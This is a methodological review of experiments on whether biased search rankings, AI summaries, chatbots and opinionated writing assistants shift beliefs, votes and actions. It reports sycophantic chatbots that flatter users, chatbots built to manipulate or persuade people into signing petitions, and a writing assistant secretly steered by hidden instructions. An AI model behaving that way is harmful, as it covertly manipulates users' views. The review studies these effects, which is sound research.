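# Do Search Rankings and AI Answers Shift What People Believe? The Experimental Evidence

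## What counts as shifting a belief, and how is it measured?

Search engines and AI systems built on language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and write their own) supply much of the information people use to form opinions. A search engine returns a ranked list of links. Above the list, it may show an answer box with one direct answer or an AI summary that a language model writes from several sources. A chatbot replies in conversation, and a writing assistant suggests words as the user types. All of these omit most of what exists on a subject, and their design determines what they include. For more than a decade, researchers have run experiments to test whether this selection changes what people think and do.

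These experiments count different things as "shifting a belief", from a changed answer in a mock election to a signature on a real petition. To see how these meanings differ, suppose a town is about to decide whether to close its main street to cars, and researchers want to know whether online information can change residents' views.

### Four choices

Selection is the choice of which facts, sources or options to show. A search engine that returned only shopkeepers' complaints would be selecting against the closure. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured selection in a chatbot that advised people on economic and social decisions. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

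To vary only the order of results, the town's search engine could offer everybody the same thirty pages, with the pages in favour of closure at the top for some residents and at the bottom for others. Epstein and Li (2024) used this design in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* A difference between their groups cannot come from the pages on offer, though it can come from which of those pages people opened.

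Framing is the choice of wording and emphasis for the same facts. "Closing the street to cars" and "giving the street to pedestrians" describe one plan. Wording alone can matter a lot. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) reports that, in one sample, support for anti-poverty spending was higher by a fifth of the whole scale when the question called it "assistance to the poor" rather than "welfare". Researchers often use "framing" more loosely. The same paper uses it for a comparison in which some people read that genetically modified organisms prevent blindness and others read that their health effects are uncertain. Those are different facts, so the comparison is at least partly one of selection.

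Suggestion means choosing what text to offer while the user writes. A resident who begins a letter to the council might see the words "would make the street safer" appear after the cursor. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), a hidden instruction made a writing assistant favour one side on whether social media is good for society, and 86% of the full sentences it offered supported that side. The user can end up presenting the system's argument as their own.

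A chatbot's answer usually involves selection, order and framing together, and an experiment that compares two chatbots often cannot separate them.

A shift is any change in an outcome caused by the selection, order or framing of information. Steering is a narrower term for a shift towards a conclusion that the full evidence would not have moved the person towards. A resident who changes her mind after reading a sound traffic study that happened to rank first has shifted. Whether the ranking steered her depends on whether the full evidence would also have changed her mind, which most experiments do not measure.

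### What the studies record

Clicks are the easiest outcome to collect and show where people directed their attention, but they are a poor guide to opinion. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding an answer box above biased search results reduced the number of results people opened by 21% but did not significantly change how far their voting preferences shifted.

Those preferences were simulated votes, in which participants say which candidate they would choose with no election at stake. A simulated vote is a coarser measure than a stated attitude, which people usually give on a scale. Suppose residents rate the street closure from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 may switch sides in a forced choice, while someone who moves from 10 to 45 probably will not, even though the second person's attitude changed far more.

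Factual accuracy is another separate measure, and it can improve while attitudes barely change. Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, showed people fact-checks of false claims during the 2020 US election campaign. The fact-checks reduced belief in the false claims by 10.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with seeing the claims alone, but changed feelings towards the politicians and groups concerned by less than a quarter of a point. People can also judge the same facts differently depending on how a question is worded. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, gave people identical figures for falling unemployment and inflation, and people rated the changes 5 to 10 points less favourably when the question mentioned the party they opposed.

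Intentions, meaning what people say they will do, are closer to action, but behaviour tends to change less than intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread), and behaviour then changed by 0.36.

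The best recent evidence suggests that researchers cannot estimate a change in behaviour by measuring the change in attitudes and discounting it by a roughly constant factor. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to sign real petitions, and recorded both attitudes and signatures. In their second study, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points but support for the petition by only 0.15 standard deviations. The chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects across the first study's 15 versions was only 0.05. With so few versions, and only eight in the second study, the studies could have missed a moderate correlation. A plausible reason for the gap is that attitudes moved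 mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already supported it but had not yet signed.

A study can find an effect on one kind of action but not on another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared people who talked to a one-sided chatbot with people who read one-sided information cards. On public policy, the chatbot groups were more willing to sign a petition but did not differ significantly in donations. On investments, they more often staked bonus money on their chosen strategy but did not differ significantly in willingness to consult an adviser.

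Attitudes and actions can still move together. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI's advantage over human persuaders on attitudes also appeared in charitable giving, where it raised the share of people who donated by 6 percentage points. But it is safer to measure each outcome separately. If a ranking raises average support for the street closure by five points, we can't tell from that how many residents will turn up to vote for it.

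### How an experiment isolates an effect

Suppose the researchers recruit 600 residents and randomly assign each to one of three search rankings of the same pages. Before and after searching, the residents say whether they favour closure.

| Ranking (200 people each) | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Pages for closure first | 100 (50%) | 130 (65%) |
| Pages against closure first | 100 (50%) | 90 (45%) |
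| Alternating order (control group) | 100 (50%) | 110 (55%) |

Random assignment makes the groups comparable. Apart from chance differences, each group has similar proportions of drivers, cyclists and shopkeepers. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that a difference between the groups' answers then reflects the difference in treatment plus some random noise.

Comparing each group with a control group separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the pages themselves. Support for closure rose by 15 percentage points among people who saw the pages for closure first, but it also rose by 5 points in the control group, which saw the pages in an alternating order. Perhaps the pages, taken together, make a better case for closure. The ranking therefore added 10 points. Among people who saw the pages against closure first, support fell by 5 points, which is 10 points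 lower than the change in the control group.

This problem has come up in real studies. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig pointed out that 6% of the control group in one well-known ranking experiment also moved towards one of the candidates, and objected that the original analysis had not used this shift as a baseline. In *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), voters' preferences moved after they talked to chatbots about the US presidential candidates. The researchers recognised that this movement alone could not establish a cause, so they added a control group that wrote down its own thoughts about the candidates instead.

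Measuring opinions before and after can distort the results, because people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it for consistency or guess what the study is about. To avoid this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models* did not ask for an overall opinion before the writing task. But asking beforehand also makes estimates more precise, because people's starting opinions account for much of the variation in their final answers. Jordan and colleagues ran six established experiments with and without a question beforehand, using 13,163 US adults. Asking beforehand made the measured effects somewhat smaller on average and much more precise, and they recommend it for most purposes. They cite a calculation that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 1,000 people when opinions are measured only afterward, and between 200 and 600 when they are also measured beforehand.

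The street experiment also pushes one group towards closure and another away from it. If searching by itself moved people in one direction, that would not explain why the two groups move apart. But comparing the two slanted groups can make the effect look larger, because the gap between them is 20 points, twice the gap between either group and the control.

Participants may also guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly, which is known as a demand effect. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) manipulated participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. The estimated limits on the resulting distortion averaged 0.13 standard deviations. A later review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (2026), concludes that the likely impact is limited and that good design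 normally deals with it. That seems right for large effects, but several effects in this field are around 0.2 standard deviations, and for those a distortion even half the size of the 2018 limit would matter. It is therefore worth checking what precautions a study took. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models*, for example, did not put its main opinion question immediately after the writing task, and only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might concern the assistant's effect on opinions.

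### Points, percentages and standardised sizes

The result of the street experiment can be reported accurately in several ways. Among people who saw the pages for closure first, the number in favour went from 100 to 130, which is a rise of 15 percentage points and an increase of 30%. The first figure is the difference between two percentages. The second, the relative increase, is the change divided by the starting number, so the same change gives a larger relative increase when the starting number is smaller. In the same group, a rise from 20 people to 50 would also be 15 points, but an increase of 150%.

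Much of the research on search rankings reports a relative figure called vote manipulation power (VMP), or just manipulation power when the topic is not an election. It is the percentage increase, from before the search to after it, in the number of people choosing the side their ranking favoured. In the street example, 200 people chose that side beforehand, 100 in each slanted group. Afterwards 240 did, 130 for closure and 110 against. The manipulation power is 20%, while the share of all 400 people choosing the favoured side rose by 10 percentage points. Epstein and Li report a manipulation power of 25% for opinions about artificial intelligence, where the favoured side went from 124 to 155 people out of 246, a rise of 12.6 points. Neither measure subtracts the drift in a control group.

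Attitude scales need a different measure, because five points on a 100-point scale and half a point on a seven-point scale are hard to compare. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If average support for closure is 58 in one group and 53 in the control group, and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the standard deviation were 10, the same five-point difference would give a d of 0.5, so d depends on how much people disagreed to begin with as well as on how far they moved.

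Calling an effect "small" can also mislead. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models*, people who wrote with the assistant that favoured social media later rated social media more positively than the control group did (d = 0.22). Among them, 45% said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

### What "no effect" means

The size of an effect depends on what it is compared with, and the studies use different comparisons. Suppose the street experiment also had a group that read nothing and stayed at 50% in favour, and another that talked to a chatbot and ended at 55%. The chatbot would have an effect of 5 points compared with reading nothing, but no effect compared with the alternating ranking.

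When the comparison is a balanced ranking, "no effect" means that the slanted ranking led people to the same conclusions as a balanced one would have. Both groups may still have changed their minds considerably. When the comparison is a results page without an AI summary, as in Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, it would mean that adding the summary made no difference. A comparison with no assistant measures the effect of the assistant's slant combined with the effect of having help at all. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models* avoids this problem by using two assistants with opposite slants, which moved people in opposite directions.

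A "neutral chatbot" can be one without a political slant or one that discusses an unrelated topic. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people discussed political topics with a liberal, conservative or neutral model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the slant. Hackenburg and colleagues' control group chatted about topics such as recycling or antibiotics, so their comparison measures the effect of the whole persuasive conversation, including any accurate information in it.

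Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment shows how a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them, can seem polarising or harmless depending on what it is compared with. They compared an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, and no chat. The ordinary chatbot drew people with opposite initial leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic one left them further apart than the ordinary one did, but the gap was not significantly different from that among people who had no chat.

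A persuasive comparison condition can also hide an effect. Akbulut and colleagues found their chatbot least effective on health, where the control group's information cards were unusually persuasive.

A failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. With 200 people in each group, and going by the final answers alone, the 10-point effect of the street ranking has a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, and the study would usually miss a true effect of 5 points. To show that a difference is negligible, researchers have to decide in advance the largest difference they would count as negligible. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this when testing whether an "AI-generated" label makes a chatbot less persuasive. The researchers set limits of 3.7 points in either direction before they began, and the 90% range of plausible values for the label's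 effect fell within those limits.

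## How far did biased search rankings shift voters in experiments?

Much of the debate about search rankings and opinion goes back to five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact*, Epstein and Robertson (2015) concluded from them that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters "by 20% or more". SEME is the shift in preferences caused by placing search results that favour one side first. The experiments give good evidence that the effect exists, but the headline percentages are easy to misread. The effect was also far smaller among voters in a real campaign than among people judging foreign politicians they had barely heard of.

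### The mock search engine

All five experiments used a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Epstein (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *America's Digital Shield*, that Kadoodle looks and works almost exactly like Google, except that the researchers choose the results and their order.

Participants first read short biographies of the candidates. They rated each candidate on overall impression, trust and liking, then said how likely they were to vote for each one and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. They then had up to 15 minutes to search on Kadoodle, which showed 30 real results, six to a page, linked to copies of real web pages. They could open any result, move between pages and stop whenever they liked. Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

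All participants in an experiment had access to the same 30 web pages. For the American experiments, three independent observers had rated how far each page favoured one candidate or the other. One group saw the pages ranked from most favourable to the first candidate to most favourable to the opponent, with neutral pages in the middle. A second group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that alternated between pages favouring each candidate. In the laboratory experiments, neither the participants nor the assistants supervising them knew the hypothesis or who was in which group.

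The four American experiments used Australia's 2010 election, in which Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott competed to be prime minister, so that participants would have few opinions about it beforehand. In the laboratory, participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 out of 10 on average. The "undecided voters" in these experiments were therefore people who knew almost nothing about the choice, not people who had followed a campaign and still couldn't decide.

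Participants seem to have used Kadoodle much as people use a real search engine. They clicked mostly on the top results, and their click pattern correlated at 0.90 with the pattern in about 300 million real clicks. They also spent most of their time on the first page of results. Each page had only six results, so a slanted ranking filled the first page with results favoring one candidate.

A first page that one-sided can look suspicious, so the researchers tried to disguise it. In their second experiment, they swapped the results in positions 4 and 27, so the first page had five results for the favoured candidate and one for the opponent. In the third, they swapped positions 3 and 28 instead, which put the opposing result higher up, where more people would see it. Fewer participants then reported noticing anything wrong.

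### The American results

The first three experiments took place in San Diego, each with 102 people in groups of 34. The researchers recruited participants through advertisements and notices in recreation centres for older people, and paid them $25 each. The fourth experiment took place online and used the same swap as the third. Its 2,100 participants came from all 50 states. The researchers recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them $1 each.

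For all five experiments, the table gives the vote manipulation power (VMP), which is the percentage increase in support for the favoured side. It also gives the rise in percentage points, calculated from the published vote counts. These counts exclude the control groups.

| Experiment | People who saw a slanted ranking | Chose the favoured candidate, before → after | VMP | Rise in percentage points |
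|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego 1, no disguise | 68 | 31 → 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
| San Diego 2, positions 4 and 27 swapped | 68 | 30 → 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego 3, positions 3 and 28 swapped | 68 | 30 → 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| US online | 1,400 | 701 → 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, 2014 | 2,150 | 728 → 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

The San Diego experiments were too small to measure the size of the effect reliably. The 95% range runs from 31% to 66% for the first experiment and from 19% to 54% for the third, so it is unclear whether the disguise weakened the effect. In the third experiment, the final votes of the three groups did not differ significantly. Epstein and Robertson noted that small samples from one city might have exaggerated the effect.

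Chance may explain part of the shift in the first experiment. The favoured candidates gained 15 supporters, 14 of them in the group whose ranking favoured Gillard, where her support rose from 8 people to 22. In the group whose ranking favoured Abbott, his support rose from 23 to 24. The Gillard group happened to start with unusually few Gillard supporters, so her support had more room to rise, and some of that rise might have happened under any ranking.

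The online study is much stronger evidence. With 700 people in each group, the 95% range for its VMP is 33.5% to 40.7%. Reweighting the sample to match the US population by age, sex, race and education gave a VMP of 36.7% by one method and 33.5% by another.

### What 37.1% means

In the online study, the ranking that favoured Gillard raised her support from 317 to 489 people out of 700, and the ranking that favoured Abbott raised his from 384 to 472 out of 700. Together, the two rankings added 260 supporters to the initial 701, an increase of 37.1%, which is the VMP.

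Among the 1,400 people in the two groups, the share choosing the favoured candidate rose from 50.1% to 68.6%, an increase of 18.6 percentage points. This means a net shift of fewer than one participant in five. The VMP is almost exactly twice the percentage-point increase because about half the participants had chosen the favoured candidate before they searched.

Katharina Zweig's main objection to VMP is that it adds together shifts towards opposing candidates, while anyone manipulating a real election would favour only one. The figures do add up this way if 37.1% is read as a share of voters. The Gillard ranking moved 24.6% of its group and the Abbott ranking 12.6%, which together make about 37.1%. If VMP is read as a growth rate, it is an average of the 54% growth in Gillard's support and the 23% growth in Abbott's, because the base of 701 also combines both groups. The average gives more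 weight to the group that began with more supporters. VMP is a legitimate measure of growth in support, but it does not give the proportion of voters who changed their minds.

The same counts can also be used to test Zweig's objection about the control group. Epstein told the Senate that opinions in control groups typically "shift very little or not at all". In the online study, Gillard's support in the control group rose from 333 to 377 participants, or 6.3 percentage points, although the ranking that group saw favoured neither candidate.

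The two rankings had about the same effect once this drift is subtracted, although the raw increase in support was about twice as large for Gillard as for Abbott. The Gillard ranking raised her support by 24.6 points, which is 18.3 points more than in the control group. The Abbott ranking raised his support by 12.6 points, while it fell by 6.3 points in the control group, a difference of 18.9 points.

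The average effect is still 18.6 points. A general drift towards Gillard adds to the shift in one group and subtracts the same amount from the other, so it cancels out when the groups are equal in size. Zweig's point about the control group therefore matters for claims about a single candidate, but it does not reduce the overall effect. The result for one candidate can be very misleading. In the second San Diego experiment, Gillard gained 11 supporters in the group whose ranking favoured her, but also 8 in the control group.

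In the online study, people who saw a slanted ranking also changed their ratings of each candidate's trustworthiness, likeability and overall impression. Compared with the control group, their ratings moved by 0.5 to 1.35 points on 10-point scales, always in the direction of the ranking. These moderate changes could produce a large swing in votes because most participants had little initial reason to prefer either candidate.

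### The study during a real election

The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election. It recruited 2,150 English-speaking voters who had not yet voted and described themselves as undecided. The rankings favoured Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi, and there was no control group. These participants knew the candidates well, with average familiarity between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10.

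Support for Gandhi rose from 115 to 144 among the 709 people whose ranking favoured him, a shift of 4.1 percentage points. Kejriwal's rose from 183 to 199 out of 688 (2.3 points), and Modi's from 430 to 462 out of 753 (4.2 points). The 77 extra supporters amount to 10.6% of the original 728, which is the VMP, and 3.6% of all 2,150 participants. Zweig summarises the shifts as between 2% and 4% of all voters, which seems the clearest way to put the result.

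The missing control group is a smaller problem for the average than for Modi's own result. If all three groups had drifted towards Modi for some reason other than the rankings, the other two candidates would have lost what he gained, so the drift would roughly cancel out in the average. But nobody can tell how much of Modi's 4.2 points came from the ranking.

VMP understates how much smaller the shift was in India than in the American study. VMP fell from 37.1% to 10.6%, a factor of 3.5, while the rise in the favoured candidate's support fell from 18.6 to 3.6 percentage points, a factor of about 5. The factors differ because VMP measures the rise relative to the candidate's starting support, which was half of participants in the American study and about a third in India.

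Familiarity with the candidates is one likely reason the effect was weaker in India. In the American online study, VMP was 38.7% among people who knew little about the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them well. In India the figures were 13.7% and 10.3%, which was not a significant difference. But the two studies differed in many other ways. Indian voters were in the middle of a campaign, 58% of participants already preferred Modi, and the researchers chose the web pages with what they called a limited understanding of Indian politics. They later hired a local consultant and adjusted the rankings. VMP was 9.5% before the change and 12.3% after, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, so the adjustment may have made no difference.

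Epstein and Robertson also report a VMP of 19.8% for India, which Zweig identifies as the source of the "20%" in the paper's summary. They calculated it after removing 56 people with what they called "oppositional" responses. Zweig explains that these people chose the favoured candidate before searching and someone else afterwards. The counts confirm this, since subtracting 56 from the initial 728 leaves 672, and a rise from 672 to 805 is 19.8%. So 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, but the higher figure includes only the 133.

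The researchers reasoned that a search company would know enough about its users to avoid showing the ranking to people who would react against it. But they identified these people by their final answers, and some people in any survey change their answers for reasons unrelated to the treatment. If the ranking had done nothing, and 56 people had moved each way by chance, excluding those who moved against the ranking would still have produced a VMP of 8.3%. The figure to use for India is therefore 10.6%, or 3.6 points.

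### The 80% figure

The claim that rankings can shift as many as 80% of voters in some groups comes from the American online study, where VMP was 80.0% among participants the researchers classed as moderate Republicans. Zweig mistakenly attributes the claim to the Indian study.

Zweig objects that the researchers compared many overlapping groups and then picked out the most extreme. With enough small groups, one is likely to show a very large effect by chance. Epstein and Robertson described the groups as "somewhat arbitrary" but argued that the differences would still be valuable to a manipulator. This holds only if the differences would appear again in new data.

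Zweig did not know how large the subgroup was, but we can estimate its size from the paper's 95% range of 62.5% to 97.5%. The usual formula for the uncertainty of a proportion reproduces the ranges for the full experiments. For this subgroup, it implies a base of 20 supporters, so the 80% appears to represent a rise from 20 to 36. The most extreme group in India, unemployed men from Kerala, had a VMP of 72.7%, which by the same calculation was a rise from 11 supporters to 19.

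*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a 2025 paper in the same series of studies, still describes the 2015 result as showing that biased results can shift the preferences of "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". Both figures are growth rates, but the paper presents them as shares of voters. The net share of voters who shifted was 18.6% in the largest American experiment and 3.6% in the Indian one.

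### From votes to winning margins

Epstein and Robertson used VMP to estimate when a search company could decide an election. Their formula is W = i × u × VMP, where W is the largest winning margin that a biased ranking could overturn, i is the share of voters with internet access, and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. They describe VMP in this formula as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed. Zweig correctly says this description is wrong and rejects the formula for that reason, but the formula gives the correct margin in one important case.

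When undecided voters are evenly split between two candidates, VMP equals the change in the margin among those voters. If a ranking moves a share s of them to the favoured candidate, that candidate's support rises from 50% to 50% plus s and the opponent's falls to 50% minus s, a gap of 2s. VMP is s divided by the starting share of one half, which is also 2s.

In the paper's example, 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided, and the VMP is 25%. Out of 1,000 voters, 80 are both online and undecided, and they start split 40 to 40. A VMP of 25% adds ten supporters to the favoured side, so the split becomes 50 to 30, a margin of 20 votes or 2% of the electorate, which matches the formula. Yet only ten of the 80 undecided voters, or 12.5%, changed their minds.

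The formula gives the correct change in margin only when the undecided voters start evenly split between the candidates. If the favoured candidate starts with only 30% of them, a VMP of 25% means a gain of 7.5 points and a change in the margin of 15 points, but the formula would give 25.

With three candidates, VMP is larger than the favoured candidate's lead even when the starting split is even. Each candidate then starts with a third of the undecided voters, so moving a share s of all undecided voters to one candidate gives a VMP of 3s. If the two opponents lose equally, each falls by half of s, and the favoured candidate leads both by 1.5s, which is half of VMP. If all the switchers come from one opponent, the favoured candidate leads the other by only s, a third of VMP.

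Epstein and Robertson state that the margin in a three-way race would be between 75% and 100% of its value in a two-way race. That range can be derived by assuming that the favoured candidate starts with half the undecided voters, but not by assuming an even three-way split. The Indian results don't support it either. Gandhi's ranking narrowed his gap with Modi by 6.5 points, and Kejriwal's narrowed his by 4.8. Modi's ranking widened his lead over Kejriwal, his nearest opponent, by 7.2 points. The average change was 6.2 points, which is below 7.9, three quarters of the 10.6% VMP.

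Zweig makes a related point with an invented example. Three groups of 600 people each start with 200 supporters for each of three candidates. In each group, the favoured candidate ends with 420 supporters and the other two with 90 each, so VMP is 110%. That is possible for a growth rate, since support has more than doubled, but the share of voters who were swayed can't exceed 100%. The share who moved is 37%, and the favoured candidate ends with a lead of 55 percentage points.

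The winning margin that biased rankings could overturn depends on the numbers used in the formula. Epstein and Robertson suggest that a VMP of at least 20% should be fairly easy to achieve in real elections. If 60% of voters are online and 10% are undecided, a VMP of 20% would overturn margins of up to 1.2%. Using the 6.2 points from India instead lowers that to about 0.4%, a third of their estimate but still more than the 0.24% they give as the winning margin in Australia in 2010. Both calculations assume that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased results and votes accordingly, which none of these experiments tested.

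### Opinions on other topics

Elections between unfamiliar politicians are a special case, so Epstein and Li applied the same design to three other questions: whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous, whether fracking (extracting oil and gas by fracturing rock) is helpful or dangerous, and whether people are born gay or choose to be. They published the results in 2024 but collected the data in March 2016, so the answers about AI predate today's chatbots by years. They recruited 1,137 participants from Mechanical Turk, admitting for each topic only people who said they had no strong beliefs about it.

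| Topic | People who saw a slanted ranking | Chose the favoured view, before → after | Manipulation power | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 246 | 124 → 155 | 25.0% | 12.6 |
| Fracking | 286 | 136 → 178 | 30.9% | 14.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 252 | 135 → 159 | 17.8% | 9.5 |

The effects were smaller than in the American election experiments but considerably larger than in India. They were smallest on sexual orientation, where participants rated their familiarity with the arguments at 7.3 out of 10, compared with about 3 for AI and about 4 for fracking. This is consistent with the smaller effects found for familiar candidates, though three topics are too few to establish a rule.

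Participants also placed themselves on an 11-point scale between the two views. Based on the published averages, all six slanted rankings moved opinion in the intended direction, by 0.65 to 1.43 points relative to the control group. The average shift for each topic was roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations.

As in the election study, the control group changes how the individual rankings compare. The ranking against fracking moved opinion 1.76 points against it, and the ranking in favour moved opinion 0.70 points towards it. The control group, which saw alternating results, also moved 0.73 points against fracking. Relative to the control group, the ranking in favour had the larger effect, at 1.43 points compared with 1.03 for the ranking against, although the raw shifts seem to show that people are easier to turn against fracking than towards it.

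### Tests by other researchers

Epstein and Li state that other studies have partly or fully replicated SEME many times, and they cite 15 works. Eight of these are by Epstein and colleagues, including one about people's willingness to disclose personal information. Later experiments from this group tend to find large effects. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the VMP was 44.1% among the 208 people who saw biased results without an answer box. The ranking seems to have worked mainly by lowering people's opinion of the opponent, whose average rating fell from 7.1 to 4.4, while their impression of the favoured candidate hardly changed.

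Evidence from other groups is more mixed, and much of it concerns a different question. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 university students whether ten medical treatments work, including melatonin for jet lag and cinnamon for diabetes. The correct answers came from systematic reviews of the medical evidence. Each student judged two treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, the student saw a page of ten results, with either eight correct and two incorrect or the reverse.

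Students gave the right answer 43% of the time without search results and 65% of the time with mostly correct results. With mostly incorrect results, they were right 23% of the time, even though one of the top three results was always correct. The share of answers that were the opposite of the truth, such as calling a useless treatment helpful, rose from 20% to about 38% when most results were incorrect.

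Pogacar and colleagues changed the mix of correct and incorrect results, so their experiment mainly tests the effect of which results appear rather than their order. They also varied whether the first correct result appeared in position 1 or position 3. When most results were correct, participants' accuracy was 70% if the top result was correct and 59% if the first two were wrong. When most results were incorrect, accuracy was 23% in both cases. The overall effect of position was not statistically significant, but with 60 students the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

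One of the works that Epstein and Li list as replications found no effect of order. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) showed 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten results, five supporting each side, on a topic such as whether zoos should exist. The researchers varied only the order, from well mixed to all of one side first, and published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. After searching, 70% of participants changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale, but the average size of the change was about the same whichever order they saw. The researchers calculated that the data were 8.6 times as likely if order made no difference as if it did.

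This result is weaker than it looks, because the main analysis measured how far attitudes moved but not in which direction. Suppose that, with a mixed order, half the participants moved one point in favour of zoos and half moved one point against, while a biased ranking moved all of them one point in favour. The biased ranking would have had a very large effect, but the average size of the change would be one point in both cases. Draws and colleagues ignored direction because the effects of rankings for and against would otherwise have cancelled out, but they could have counted movement towards the favoured side as positive and movement away from it as negative. They also planned their sample to detect a moderate effect, so the study might have missed a small one.

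This study also doesn't directly contradict the election experiments. Kadoodle's slanted rankings put five or six results for one side on a first page of six, while participants in this study always had five results for each side in front of them. The 2015 design can't separate the effect of the results' order from the effect of their content.

Three studies from 2024 came closer to ordinary searching. *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) showed people up to ten results in either the most or the least biased order, as measured by a score the researchers had devised. Bias significantly predicted how opinions changed only among people who clicked on at least one result. Reading the results plausibly increases a ranking's influence. But people decided whether to click after seeing the ranking, so those who clicked in one group may differ from those who clicked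 in the other, and random assignment no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

*Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024) followed 1,321 people through sessions of three searches on debated topics. The degree of bias in the results affected what they clicked on, but not how much their attitudes changed. Less open-minded participants seemed to shift in different directions depending on when in the session they saw the biased results, but this pattern needs to be confirmed in a new sample.

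In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), 257 people searched the same 40 results, ranked in different orders. Those who saw biased rankings interacted less with the page, and 19% of participants abandoned the search. Laboratory studies that pay people to research a topic may miss this response, and someone who leaves the page is less likely to be persuaded by it.

The most recent test, *From SERPs to Sound* (2026), combined search results pages with AI-generated podcasts, each of which could support a view, oppose it or be neutral. Neither slant changed attitudes significantly compared with the neutral version. Opposing content had an estimated effect of about 0.15 standard deviations in the expected direction, too small for the study to distinguish from zero. That would be well below the effects in the American election experiments, but none of the studies described here repeated those experiments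 outside Epstein's group. The independent studies used different topics, page designs and measures, so they don't show whether the large shifts among people who knew nothing about the candidates would appear again if other researchers ran the same experiments.

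## Does writing with a biased AI assistant change the writer's own view?

Unlike a search ranking, a writing assistant affects what people write as well as what they read, and they may come to believe their own text. In experiments published in 2023 and 2026, people wrote a short essay with a biased assistant and then answered a survey. Their answers were closer to the assistant's position than those of people who had written alone. The shifts were modest, and researchers have not established why they happen.

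Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They call this kind of influence latent persuasion, which works through a tool that the person is using for another purpose. In ordinary persuasion, somebody composes a message to convince an audience, whereas a language model can favour an opinion without anybody intending it, and that opinion may differ by product or user.

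### The social media experiment

The researchers asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a post, on a mock-up of Reddit, about whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 people wrote without help. Another 508 saw suggested arguments that social media is good for society, and 491 saw suggested arguments that it is bad. The suggestions came from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that predates ChatGPT.

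When a participant stopped typing for about a second and a half, a suggestion of at least two sentences began to appear letter by letter after the cursor. Participants could accept it word by word with the tab key, ask for a different one, or keep typing.

GPT-3 continues whatever text it receives, so the researchers controlled the opinion in its suggestions by adding text that participants could not see. At the start of each draft, the software inserted the discussion question and an instruction to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. In early tests, the suggestions began to shift to the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, to write one more sentence on why social media is good (or bad).

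Even with both instructions in place, only 62% of suggestions supported the intended side when the assistant completed a sentence that the participant had begun, compared with 86% when it wrote a full sentence. Another 19% of the completions argued that social media is both good and bad.

### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 people judged the opinion in each sentence of the finished posts. In the control group, 38% of sentences were critical of social media and 28% were favourable. According to the study, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant.

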